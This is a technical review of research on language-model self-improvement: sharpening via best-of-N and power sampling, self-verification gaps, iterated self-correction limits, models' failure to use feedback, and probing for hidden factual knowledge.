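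$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

A low coefficient means good coverage. If the top response has a probability of 5% on every prompt, the coefficient is 20. But a few hard prompts can dominate the coefficient. If the probability is 50% on 99 prompts and 0.01% on one more, the coefficient is about 102, nearly all of it from the last prompt.

The main theorem gives a lower bound on the cost. For any $C$ and $\epsilon$, there is a class $\Pi$ of models, with coverage coefficients of at most about $C$, on which every algorithm in this framework needs at least about

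$$m \gtrsim \frac{C \log |\Pi|}{\epsilon^2\,(1 + \log(C/\epsilon))}$$

samples to push the top response above one half on all but a share $\epsilon$ of prompts. Doubling $C$ nearly doubles the cost, and halving $\epsilon$ nearly quadruples it. The term $\log |\Pi|$ reflects how many models the algorithm has to tell apart. This is a worst-case result, so sharpening a particular model may be much cheaper.

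Coverage can be extremely low for long responses. A 500-token response has a probability of about 0.7% if each token has a probability of 99%, but only about $10^{-23}$ if each has 90%. Huang and colleagues therefore also prove versions of their results that accept a response scoring close to the top, which requires much less coverage.

They analyse two algorithms. The first samples $N$ responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest self-reward, and fine-tunes the model on the kept responses. The model can then give a good response in one attempt. The number of samples per prompt must grow in proportion to $C_{\text{cov}}/\epsilon$, and for a fixed $\delta$ the total number of samples matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The bound doesn't apply to a variant that decides separately for each prompt how many samples to draw, and the total number of samples this variant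 needs grows with $1/\epsilon$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$.

The second algorithm uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce responses that earn a high reward. Here the reward is the self-reward, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the base model:

$$\max_{\hat\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi)$$

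The best possible $\hat\pi$ is proportional to $\pi^{1 + 1/\beta}$. A penalty of $\beta = 1/3$ raises every probability to the fourth power and rescales the results to add up to one. A smaller penalty means a higher power and a sharper model. This algorithm needs a very high power to separate near-ties. If the top response is only 0.2% more probable than the next, making it 100 times as probable takes a power of about 2,300. Choosing the best of $N$ avoids this problem, because any difference in score decides between two samples.

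Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can explore by giving a bonus for trying responses unlike those it has already seen. Suppose the score of every response depends on a weighted sum of $d$ known features. An algorithm can then estimate the weights from the scores of some responses and use them to predict the scores of responses the model has never sampled. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed then depends on $d$ and other properties of the problem but not on coverage, while best-of-$N$ can need a number of samples that grows exponentially with $d$.

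So exploration can find $y^*$ even when ordinary sampling would practically never produce it. But the base model's probabilities determine $y^*$ before the search begins, so if $y^*$ is wrong, exploration only finds that wrong response more efficiently.

### When a higher power helps

Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power gives 0.0625, 0.0081 and 0.0016, or 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02 when rescaled to sum to 1. The model's accuracy on this question rises from 50% to 87% if the first answer is right, but falls from 30% to 11% if the second is right.

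Whether this helps overall depends on how often each answer is right. Across many questions with these same three probabilities, a well-calibrated model's first answer is right 50% of the time, its second 30% and its third 20%. Sampling from the original probabilities then gives an accuracy of 38%. Raising them to the fourth power increases accuracy to 47%, and higher powers bring it closer to 50%. But if the first answer is right on only 20% of the questions and the second on the other 80%, the fourth power lowers accuracy from 34% to 26%, and higher powers bring it closer to 20%.

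Sharpening can help even a poorly calibrated model. If one of the model's top two answers is always right, raising the probabilities to the fourth power improves accuracy whenever the top answer is right more than about 34% of the time. Sharpening can therefore help even when the top answer is wrong on most questions, which may explain why it works as often as it does. As the power increases further, though, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the top answer is right.

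### Fifty samples per question

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-$N$ on seven models, including GPT-3.5 and four from Microsoft's Phi family. For each question, they sampled $N = 50$ responses and kept the one with the highest probability. The six tasks were GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics problems), true-or-false logic questions, and multiple-choice questions in college biology, physics and chemistry.

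Choosing the response the model scored highest from many samples beat a single random sample for every model on every task. A fairer comparison is with decoding at temperature zero, which also favours probable responses and needs only one attempt. Results against that baseline were mixed, though every model improved on at least one task and every task had at least one model that improved. Most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 samples.

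Accuracy sometimes fell as the number of samples grew. Huang and colleagues give two reasons. First, a weak model's probabilities are a poor guide to which responses are right, as with Llama-3.2-3B. Second, every extra token lowers a response's total probability, so the most probable response tends to be short. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 lost accuracy because the selected responses left out reasoning steps it needed. Dividing the log-probability by length, or taking a majority vote on the final answers, generally gave larger gains.

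For nearly every question, at least one of the 50 samples was correct, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that a better self-reward could achieve more. That inference is reasonable for the mathematics problems but weak for the true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, where 50 random guesses would almost certainly include the right option.

Huang and colleagues also tried the fine-tuning algorithm on four combinations of model and task that had looked promising. Relative to the base model's accuracy at temperature zero, Phi-3.5-Mini improved by 19.2% on MATH, 12.5% on the logic questions and 1.8% on GSM8K, and Mistral-7B improved by 8.9% (±5.6) on MATH. These figures probably overstate the gains slightly, because they come from the best version of each model in the whole training run, and an unaided loop has no answer key with which to pick that version by its accuracy.

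### Sampling from a powered distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, try to get the benefit of a higher power $\alpha$ without training the model. They aim to sample whole responses with probability proportional to $\pi^\alpha$, whereas lowering the temperature raises the probability of each next token to a power separately.

An example adapted from Karan and Du shows the difference. Suppose a model responds AB with probability 0.4, CD with 0.3 and CE with 0.3, so the first letter is C 60% of the time. If we raise the probabilities to the fourth power and renormalize at each letter, C comes first 84% of the time. If we do this to whole responses instead, A comes first 61% of the time, because AB is the most probable single response. Karan and Du argue that sharpening whole responses is valuable for reasoning, since a step can look likely and still lead only to unlikely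 continuations.

Sampling from $\pi^\alpha$ directly is infeasible because rescaling the probabilities would require a sum over every possible response. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard sampling method that needs only the ratios between probabilities. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, goes back to a random earlier point, and rewrites the text from there. The algorithm then keeps the old or new version, with odds that favour the more probable one. After ten rewrites, the model moves on to the next block. The procedure generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as writing one response.

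Their results on 500 problems from MATH, with $\alpha = 4$, were as follows:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 49.8% | 40.0% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 62.8% | 47.8% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 70.6% | 50.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer key | 78.5% | 74.0% | 40.6% |

Power sampling came within four points of reinforcement learning on both Qwen models without using an answer key. But lowering the temperature accounts for most of the gain, 19.4 of the 25.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The largest gain in the paper was on programming problems, where power sampling raised Phi-3.5-mini from 21.3% to 73.2%, though low temperature alone reached 58.5%. Power sampling beat reinforcement learning by almost 60 points on these problems, partly because reinforcement learning had lowered the model's score to 13.4%.

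Several later papers aim to make sampling more efficient. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) uses a few trial continuations to estimate how promising each possible next token is. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) concentrates the rewriting on places where the model's next-token predictions are uncertain. *Power-SMC* (2026) writes many responses in parallel and regularly replaces the less promising ones with copies of the others.

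Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, question whether these methods sample from the powered distribution at all. They ran Power-SMC with 64 parallel responses and found that by the end these descended from only six distinct beginnings. They then tried a much cruder method, keeping the four most probable of 16 partial responses every 64 tokens and copying them. On the MATH problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.0% with this method and 70.6% with Power-SMC, compared with 63.1% at low temperature. So a search for probable text seems to explain nearly all the gain.

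Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the powered distribution itself, using reinforcement learning with log-probability as the reward. This is essentially Huang and colleagues' second algorithm. A version of Qwen2.5-7B already trained as a chat assistant improved from 75.4% at low temperature to 78.4% on MATH, and from 35.1% to 41.0% on graduate-level science questions. Phi-3.5-mini gained about two points on MATH and nothing on science. The plain Qwen2.5-7B broke down and produced very short responses, the same fault that Huang and colleagues saw in GPT-3.5. The cruder samplers had avoided this only because they never got close to the powered distribution. I think this is the paper's most informative result because it shows that better sharpening can make a model worse.

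Sharpening also seems to help less on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran Karan and Du's sampler on three newer base models. On the 500 MATH problems, it beat ordinary sampling by 2.4 to 3.5 points. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which are much harder, it gave no consistent gain over temperature zero. With Qwen3-8B, for example, it scored 16.7% on the 2024 problems, compared with 20.0% at temperature zero.

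The MATH gains came mostly from solving the same problems more reliably. In eight attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B solved 400 of the 500 at least once with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling. It solved two problems only with power sampling and ten only with ordinary sampling. This is the expected result if sharpening moves probability toward responses that were already likely.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but wherever a version trained with an answer key ranked a different next token first, they used that version's token. Replacing about 4% of the tokens raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained version's 19.3%. When they instead used the base model's top-ranked token at such places, after the same opening word, accuracy reached only 14.7%. The base model could therefore write most of a correct solution,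 but its first choice was wrong at a few important points, and sharpening can't fix those errors by making the model more decisive.

### One probable response or several that agree

The most probable response doesn't always contain the most probable answer. In the example with AB, CD and CE, suppose that CD and CE are different workings with the same final answer. That answer has a probability of 60%, and a majority vote would choose it. Taking the fourth power reduces it to 39%, because this favors AB, the most probable single response.

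Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that this happens in practice. They sampled eight responses to each problem and compared an equal vote with a vote weighted to imitate a power of four. Under that weighting, a response seven times as probable as another counts 343 times as much. The weighted vote did worse than the equal vote in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. In the worst case, Nemotron-4B on olympiad-level mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 34.1% with the equal vote to 15.7% with the weighted vote, which was below the 21.5% scored by a single sample.

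In one setting that Yang and colleagues examined, the fourth power increased the average probability of a correct response from 43.3% to 46.4%. But it increased the probability of the leading wrong answer even more, so the correct answer went from an average of 13.2 points ahead of that answer to 7.2 points behind it. This made a vote over many samples more likely to be wrong, even though a single sample was more likely to be right.

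Both procedures are forms of sharpening, with different self-rewards. Huang and colleagues treat majority voting as a self-reward that gives a response the combined probability of all the responses that share its answer. The vote therefore converges on the most probable answer, while plain log-probability favors the most probable single response. The same model can have a different ceiling under each self-reward, and on these benchmarks the ceiling was usually higher with voting.

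### Whether the ceiling is fixed

If the self-reward is fixed, a loop that keeps searching for higher-scoring answers eventually becomes as accurate as the top-scored answer. If that answer is right on 60% of questions, more samples or exploration will bring the loop's accuracy closer to 60% but won't raise it above that in the long run.

A loop that stops early can do better if the highest scores are misleading. Suppose one in a thousand responses to a question is wrong but scores higher than the right one. A search through 50 samples has a 5% chance of including such a response, and a search through 5,000 has a 99% chance. Karan and Du found that a power of four worked better than higher powers, and they note that the most probable response isn't necessarily the best. But they chose that power by looking at benchmark scores, which an unaided loop doesn't have, so it has no direct way to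 tell when to stop.

The ceiling also moves if the self-reward changes. Log-probability measures how likely the model was to write a response, which may be a poor guide to what it would conclude after checking. Asked to factor 8,051, a model might assign a higher probability to 73 × 97 than to 83 × 97, since both products end in 1. A critic that must judge immediately may make the same mistake. If it can write out the multiplication, it gets 7,081 for the first pair and 8,051 for the second, and the correct factors become the top-scored answer. The two critics have the same weights and question, and differ only in how much working they do.

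Huang and colleagues count a model's verdict on its own response as a self-reward, so their general definition covers a critic that reasons at length, though they didn't test one. In their terms, each limit on how much the critic can write defines a separate self-reward with its own top-scored answers and ceiling. Raising the limit doesn't necessarily raise the ceiling, because a critic that writes more also has more chances to make a mistake or talk itself into a wrong answer.

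The lower bound also assumes that every response comes from the base model's distribution for the original prompt, but revision adds a critique to that prompt. This can make an answer probable no matter how rarely the model gave it at first, as in the razor example. If the critique is right, revision may therefore reach an answer with far fewer samples than the model's original coverage would suggest.

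Sharpening on log-probability only moves probability toward answers the model already recognises, almost by definition. If the critic can reason before it gives a score, whether this is still true of self-critique depends on how much reasoning counts as recognition. If the critic has to do the multiplication before it prefers 83 × 97, it seems more natural to say that the model worked out the answer than that it already recognised it.

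## Repeated self-checking on mathematics, Sudoku and trivia questions

The experiments on sharpening mostly scored answers by their probability. Asking the model to judge each answer might work better, especially if it can reason before it decides. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much such judgments help on school arithmetic, small Sudoku puzzles and trivia. Their models only chose among finished answers, but other researchers have tested models that repeatedly revise their answers.

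### Filtering answers by the model's own verdicts

Let $J(f)$ be the accuracy of a model $f$, averaged over the questions and over the answers it samples. A judge $g$ scores each answer, and a filter keeps the answers that score above some threshold. If $f_g$ stands for the answers that survive, the generation-verification gap is

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

In self-critique, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. Suppose the model answers a question 100 times and is right 60 times. It then judges its own answers, accepting 56 of the 60 right ones and 24 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 80 accepted answers, 56 are right, or 70%, so the gap on this question is ten percentage points. If the model accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, accuracy would stay at 60% and the gap would be zero.

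A model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, and its few remaining errors are probably hard to spot. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement and then averages over questions:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{questions}}\left[\frac{\text{accuracy after filtering} - \text{accuracy before}}{1 - \text{accuracy before}}\right]$$

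Going from 60% to 70% on a question gives a relative gap of 25%, and so does going from 90% to 92.5%.

Song and colleagues tested base models, which haven't had the later training that turns them into chat assistants, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and gave one verdict on each answer. The researchers compared several ways of asking for the verdict. The quickest uses the probability that the model gives to "Correct" rather than "Incorrect" as its next word. Another asks for a justification of up to 50 words, followed by a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 1 to 10. In a third, the model compares answers in pairs and picks the winners in a knockout tournament. The models gave their verdicts unaided, but Song and colleagues chose the thresholds that worked best, which requires an answer key. The same thresholds suited most models, so this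 help was probably small.

The table gives the accuracy of four Qwen-2 models before filtering and, in brackets, the gap in percentage points. Each model's name includes its number of weights in billions. The arithmetic and Sudoku judges wrote out their reasoning, and the trivia judge gave one-word verdicts.

| Model | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 4×4 Sudoku | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% (+0.2) | 0.7% (−0.1) | 6.5% (−0.1) |
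| Qwen-2 1.5B | 48.8% (+1.3) | 0.6% (0.0) | 13.9% (0.0) |
| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4% (+2.4) | 2.1% (−0.1) | 29.1% (+0.8) |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% (+2.5) | 8.8% (+17.0) | 41.5% (+0.3) |

On arithmetic, the relative gap grew with the amount of compute used to train the model. When the judge gave scores from 1 to 10, the gap was 1.6% for the smallest Qwen-2 model and 10.0%, 13.7% and 14.3% for successively larger ones. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Their full results include at least one exception, Qwen-1.5 7B, which had a smaller relative gap than the 4B model in the same family. The plain gap showed no such trend.

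They also conclude that the smallest models can't improve themselves. This holds for verdicts with a written justification, but not for every one-word verdict. Qwen-2 0.5B gained 4.6 points on arithmetic when the filter kept each question's answers with the highest probability of "Correct". With one fixed threshold for all questions, the same kind of verdict lowered its score by 6.6 points. So even this small model recognised right answers to some extent, and it lost most of that ability when it had to justify its verdict in writing.

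### Sudoku and trivia

Self-critique had mixed results on 4×4 Sudoku, although the task looks ideal for it. Every row, column and 2×2 block must contain the numbers 1 to 4, so checking a finished grid means looking at twelve groups of four cells. For Sudoku of arbitrary size, finding a solution is NP-hard while checking one is fast. Qwen-2 72B improved from 8.8% to 25.8%, a much larger gain than any model made on arithmetic. Among the other base models, only Llama-3.1 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B gained more than a percentage point, and several large ones lost accuracy.

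Song and colleagues suggest that most models' training text contained plenty of checked arithmetic but very little checked Sudoku, so only the largest models could work out how to check a Sudoku solution. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. The experiment shows that a check can be easy for a computer program and still too hard for a language model. A Sudoku puzzle determines its solution, just as 8,051 determines its factors, so the smaller models failed only because they couldn't carry out the check.

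The filter barely helped on trivia. Song and colleagues tested it on 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, and no model gained as much as one point. Llama-2 13B lost 2.3 points at one of the thresholds. They had predicted this, because answering a trivia question correctly depends on whether the model learned the fact in training, and a model that never learned it has nothing to check an answer against.

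This is the best evidence so far that self-critique can't supply missing facts, though it covers only one-word verdicts. The filter also tests only whether the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones on the same question. A model might correctly rate itself as weak on nineteenth-century composers and still be unable to pick out which of its five guesses is right. One-word verdicts could also miss facts that the model learned in training and can recognise but rarely produces.

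### Why the gain runs out

Song and colleagues then fine-tuned each of four Qwen-1.5 models on the arithmetic answers that had passed its own filter, and repeated the procedure with the new models. The gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly in the larger models as in the smaller ones. With one-word verdicts, it almost disappeared after a single round. On the MATH competition problems, the gap took about four rounds to close.

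Some of the improvement came from formatting rather than self-critique. After one round, the 7B and 14B models had learned to put their final answer in the format the scoring software expected, which made them more accurate than their filtered answers had been.

Suppose a judge passes 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and training reproduces the filtered answers exactly. Each round then multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.5, so accuracy on a question that starts at 50% rises to 60%, then 69%, then 77%. If the judge did this well on every question, accuracy would eventually approach 100%. If the gap reaches zero well before that, there must be questions on which the judge passes wrong answers at least as often as right ones.

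Now suppose the judge is good on two-thirds of the questions but has the percentages reversed on the other third, passing 90% of wrong answers and 60% of right ones. The model again starts at 50% accuracy on every question. After ten rounds, it is right 98% of the time on the first group and 2% of the time on the second. Overall accuracy has risen to 66% and almost stopped rising. But the share of questions that the model gets right at least once in ten attempts has fallen from 99.9% to 72%.

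Song and colleagues tracked pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Over the rounds, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, so the model became more reliable but lost some right answers it used to find occasionally. When they filtered answers with the answer key instead of the model's own judgments, pass@k didn't fall. It still fell when the 72B model judged the 7B model's answers, because the larger model also let some wrong answers through.

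### Two rates and a limit

Revision has a similar limit. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe each round with two rates. The confidence level, CL, is the probability that a right answer is still right after revision. The critique score, CS, is the probability that a wrong answer becomes right. The accuracy after round $t$ is then

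$$A_t = A_{t-1} \cdot CL + (1 - A_{t-1}) \cdot CS$$

The first term counts the right answers that survive and the second counts the wrong ones that the model fixes. If both rates stay constant, accuracy stops changing when the two sides are equal. Setting $A_t = A_{t-1} = U$ and solving gives

$$U = \frac{CS}{1 - CL + CS}$$

Each round multiplies the distance from this limit by $CL - CS$. With a CL of 0.9 and a CS of 0.2, the limit is 0.2/0.3, or about 67%. A model that starts at 60% rises to 62% after one round and 63.4% after two. A model that starts at 80% falls to 76% and then 73.2%, even though it fixes a fifth of its errors each round.

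A more accurate model therefore has more right answers to spoil and fewer errors to fix. If a model is right half the time and fixes 20% of its errors, its accuracy rises as long as it spoils fewer than 20% of its right answers. For a model that is right 90% of the time and fixes the same share of its errors, the limit is about 2.2%. Stronger models may also fix a smaller share of their errors than weaker ones do. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six recent models, attributes this finding to Li's *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026). The proposed explanation is that strong models avoid shallow mistakes, so the ones they still make are deeper.

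If an answer key stops the model as soon as its answer is correct, the model never abandons a correct answer, so CL is 1. Accuracy then approaches 100% over repeated rounds as long as the model has some chance of correcting a wrong answer (CS above zero). With a CS of 0.2 and a starting accuracy of 60%, accuracy reaches 96% after ten rounds.

Yang and colleagues tested the recursion on eight models and eight sets of questions. They estimated CL and CS from a single round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions fitted well. They also chose Llama3-8B's first answers to vary its starting accuracy from 0% to 100%, and found that its final accuracy was always the same.

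### Fixes that a second attempt would have made anyway

The rates don't show whether the model criticized its answers. Suppose a model always gets seven of twelve questions right and gets each of the other five right 20% of the time, so its average accuracy is 8/12, or 67%. Suppose it then "revises" by discarding its answers and answering again from scratch.

Most of the model's right answers come from the seven easy questions, where the second answer is sure to be right too. Over all twelve questions, 90% of right answers stay right. All of its wrong answers come from the five hard questions, and 20% of those answers become right. The model therefore has a CL of 0.9 and a CS of 0.2, as in the example above, even though it cannot criticise anything. Its accuracy is 67% both before and after the revision.

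This matters for the results of Yang and colleagues because their revision prompt just asks the question again. Their recursion would fit a model that ignored its previous answer about as well as one that examined it carefully. A model that ignored the answers it was given would return to its usual accuracy in one round, so a slower return shows that the previous answer had some influence. But a tendency to copy that answer would also slow the return.

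A revision that corrects a wrong answer doesn't prove that the critique found the error. A fair test compares self-critique with an equal number of fresh attempts by the same model, preferably using the same amount of compute.

### Revision experiments since 2023

The best-known negative result still comes from Huang, Chen and colleagues, who published it at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2024. GPT-3.5's accuracy on school arithmetic fell by 0.8 points in the first round of self-checking and 0.4 in the second. In terms of the recursion, GPT-3.5 started above its limit. The two drops would put that limit at about 74.3%, though two rounds are too few to trust the figure.

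Some later results look much better. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports averages over several models for Self-Refine, in which a model writes feedback on its answer, revises it, and repeats. Accuracy rose from 86.5% to 91.7% on school arithmetic and from 75.1% to 81.8% on MATH, but by only 1.1 points on commonsense questions. The largest gain was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, where accuracy rose from 18.6% to 40.7%. The starting score is below the 25% expected from random guessing, which suggests that the scoring software couldn't read many of the first answers and that part of the gain came from revision making them readable.

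For small and medium-sized models, *The Calibration Floor* (2026) splits the change in accuracy after self-correction into a part that comes from different answers and a part that comes from whether the software could extract an answer at all. Some apparent self-correction only repairs the answer's format, the same effect Song and colleagues found after their first round of training.

Extra attempts are the other confounder. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, separated them from feedback in thirteen open models with 1 to 120 billion weights. Each model had up to ten attempts at a problem. In one condition it saw its earlier attempts and simply tried again. In another it also got feedback that it had written itself, and in a third the feedback came from another model acting as teacher. The figures below are the average accuracy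 after ten attempts:

| Task | Trying again | Own feedback | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-level mathematics | 43.9% | 48.6% | 60.5% |
| Competitive programming | 52.8% | 57.0% | 68.7% |
| Abstract grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 18.2% | 26.9% | 33.2% |

On a fourth task, puzzles about unfamiliar languages, self-written feedback changed the score by about a point at most. On the mathematics problems, just trying again added 20.7 points to the first attempt's score, and the model's own feedback added only about four more. Self-critique helped most on the grid puzzles, where it added 8.7 points beyond the gain from retrying.

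A checking program stopped each run as soon as the answer was right, so none of the runs was unaided, and the gains from self-feedback are probably higher than an unaided loop would produce. The last column is also inflated, because Cupiał and colleagues picked the best teacher for each model after seeing the results.

Two studies of small models seem to disagree about whether critique is worth the extra computation. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) tested models such as Llama-3.1-8B and reports that adding an explicit critique made revision work better in most settings. The models kept recovering right answers over several rounds and lost few of them. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights and gave each method the same number of tokens as plain repeated sampling. No method did significantly better than sampling. Six results were significantly worse,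 all from methods that ask the model to judge or rewrite its own output.

Both results can be true, because a critique may improve a revision and still be a poorer use of tokens than sampling a few more fresh answers. *Sample More, Reflect Less* calls the pattern suggestive after counting results from the same questions only once (p = 0.06).

The large gains that Stav and colleagues found on satisfiability problems are harder to explain as luck on a second attempt. Mistral Large went from 35% to 65% correct, so it must have fixed at least 46% of its wrong answers, which is higher than its 35% success rate on the first attempt. Fresh attempts could still account for much of this gain if the model had about an even chance of solving many of the problems it first got wrong. But because these answers are so easy to check, there is a fairly strong case that revision reaches answers the model had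 not stated.

### Errors that author and critic share

Checking an answer several times works well if each check is a new chance to notice the mistake. Suppose each review catches 40% of a model's wrong answers and never rejects a right one. If the reviews were independent, five would miss only 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of the errors.

But suppose the 40% is an average over two kinds of error. Half the errors are slips in calculation, and each review catches 80% of these. The other half come from misreading the question, and the model misreads it the same way at every review. Five reviews then catch almost all the slips and none of the misreadings, so they miss 50% of the errors. PaLM-2-L solved the razor problem on review because it read the offer correctly the second time. If it had kept overlooking the free pack, it would have confirmed the price of 75 cents at every review.

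Repetition also creates unjustified confidence. If 40% of the model's answers are wrong to begin with, an answer that passes one review has a 29% chance of being wrong. If it passes five, someone who thinks the reviews are independent would put the chance at 5%, but in this example it is 25%.

*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), a preprint that has not been through peer review, turns this into a general argument. It assumes that a hidden variable $Z$, the model's pattern of failure, affects both its answers and its verdicts, and that the verdicts are otherwise independent of each other. If $C$ is whether the answer is correct and $V_1, \dots, V_k$ are the verdicts, and correctness influences the verdicts only through $Z$, then

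$$I(C; V_1, \dots, V_k) \le I(C; Z)$$

for any number of rounds $k$. This is the data-processing inequality again, with the failure pattern as the bottleneck. The result depends on the assumptions, and the preprint acknowledges that the bound has little practical force until somebody finds an independent way to measure $Z$.

Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models judge the same arithmetic answer 64 times. The larger models nearly always gave the same verdict, so asking them again would have added very little. When the models scored their own answers from 1 to 10, every model's most common score was 10.

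Asking in a different way helped more than repeating the same question. For Qwen-2 1.5B on arithmetic, the gap was 5.3 points with one-word verdicts, 2.8 with written scores, and 7.7 when only answers that passed both checks were kept. Both checks used the same weights, so a model's errors as a critic depend partly on the prompt. This somewhat weakens the shared-error argument, because an unaided loop can use several fixed prompts.

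Song and colleagues also let models judge each other's answers. The gap was larger when the judge was stronger and smaller when the model writing the answers was stronger, because a stronger model's errors were harder to detect. In self-critique, the same model does both jobs, so a better model is better at finding errors, but its own errors are also harder to find.

### Good feedback that models don't use

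Accurate outside feedback helps models correct their responses but is not always enough, which suggests that missing information is not the only obstacle. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model asked to improve flawed responses fixed the problem in 70% of naturalistic cases by itself and in 89% with the user's feedback. A small model fixed 26% by itself and 53% with feedback.

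In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this failure comes from poor feedback. They gave GPT-4.1 mini the correct answer to each problem, along with a full solution where one existed, and had it explain the mistakes in another model's attempt. A filter removed the final answer from the explanation, and the other model then tried again, up to ten times. The models tested included Llama-4 Maverick and Claude 3.7, both from early 2025, and the tasks ranged from trivia to the AIME mathematics examination.

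Jiang and colleagues compared the results with a target accuracy, which an ideal model would reach by making full use of the feedback. Every model improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below the target. Even the best were 15–25% below it on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA. Detailed explanations helped a good deal more than a message saying only that the answer was wrong. On AIME, they raised Maverick's final accuracy by 26.7 points, to 73.3%.

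The researchers then had OpenAI's o4-mini sort Claude 3.7's remaining failures by cause, and human annotators agreed with its labels 96% of the time. Depending on the task, in 63% to 100% of the failures the feedback was clear and correct but Claude failed to use it. On the multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to the same one or two options after being told those options were wrong.

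*More Yap Less Meaning* found the same weakness when models wrote the feedback themselves. Small models saw the right answers to questions they had got wrong, wrote hints that didn't give the answers away, and then tried the questions again with the hints attached. Accuracy rose by only 4.4% on average, even though the models had the answers when they wrote the hints. Many of the hints were too general or contradicted themselves, and longer hints were associated with smaller gains.

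A model correcting itself unaided therefore has to find the error and then act on the diagnosis. Cupiał and colleagues found that the gains from feedback varied much more with the model that received it than with the model that wrote it. First-attempt accuracy poorly predicted how well a model would use feedback. For instance, GPT-OSS-120B started ahead of Gemma4-31B on three of the four tasks but usually finished behind it.

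Nobody has a good explanation for this resistance yet. Jiang and colleagues found that raising the sampling temperature each round made little difference. Drawing 25 answers and discarding those the model had already tried worked better, but every task still fell short of its target. A model's confidence in its first answer didn't predict whether it would resist, and neither did the number of reasoning steps or how well known the people and places in the question were. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone can't fully explain the resistance.

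## Facts that a model recognises but does not state

The trivia filter that Song and colleagues tested could choose only among answers the model had written. If a model learned a fact in training but almost never writes it, such a filter can rarely select it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such facts in *Inside-Out*. They compared the answers that models write with the answers the models accept as true, and with the models' activations, which are the numbers their layers compute as they process text.

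### Counting correctly ordered pairs

One reply is a poor test of whether a model knows a fact. The reply may change with the wording of the question or the sampling method, and a model that knows where the Empire State Building is should accept both "NYC" and "New York City". Gekhman and colleagues instead collect many plausible answers to a question, pair each correct answer with each incorrect one, and count the pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. For a question $q$ and a scoring method $S$,

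$$K(q; S) = \frac{\text{pairs in which } S \text{ scores the correct answer higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

If $K = 1$, every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, which counts as full knowledge of the fact under this definition. Random scores would give a $K$ of about 0.5.

They compare four ways of scoring an answer. The first is $P(a \mid q)$, the probability that the model writes answer $a$ to question $q$, and the second adjusts this probability for the answer's length. The third is the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct, similar to the one-word verdicts in the trivia test. The fourth uses a linear probe, a small classifier that converts a weighted sum of the model's activations into a probability that the answer is correct.

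The first three scores use only the model's output probabilities. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on activations gives a higher average $K$ than every score based on outputs, by a statistically significant margin. Nobody can test every possible output score, so the measured gap depends partly on how well the researchers worded the request for a verdict.

### The maker of the Volvo B58

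The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. When Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B which company produces the Volvo B58, the candidate answers scored as follows:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | "True" verdict | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
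| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

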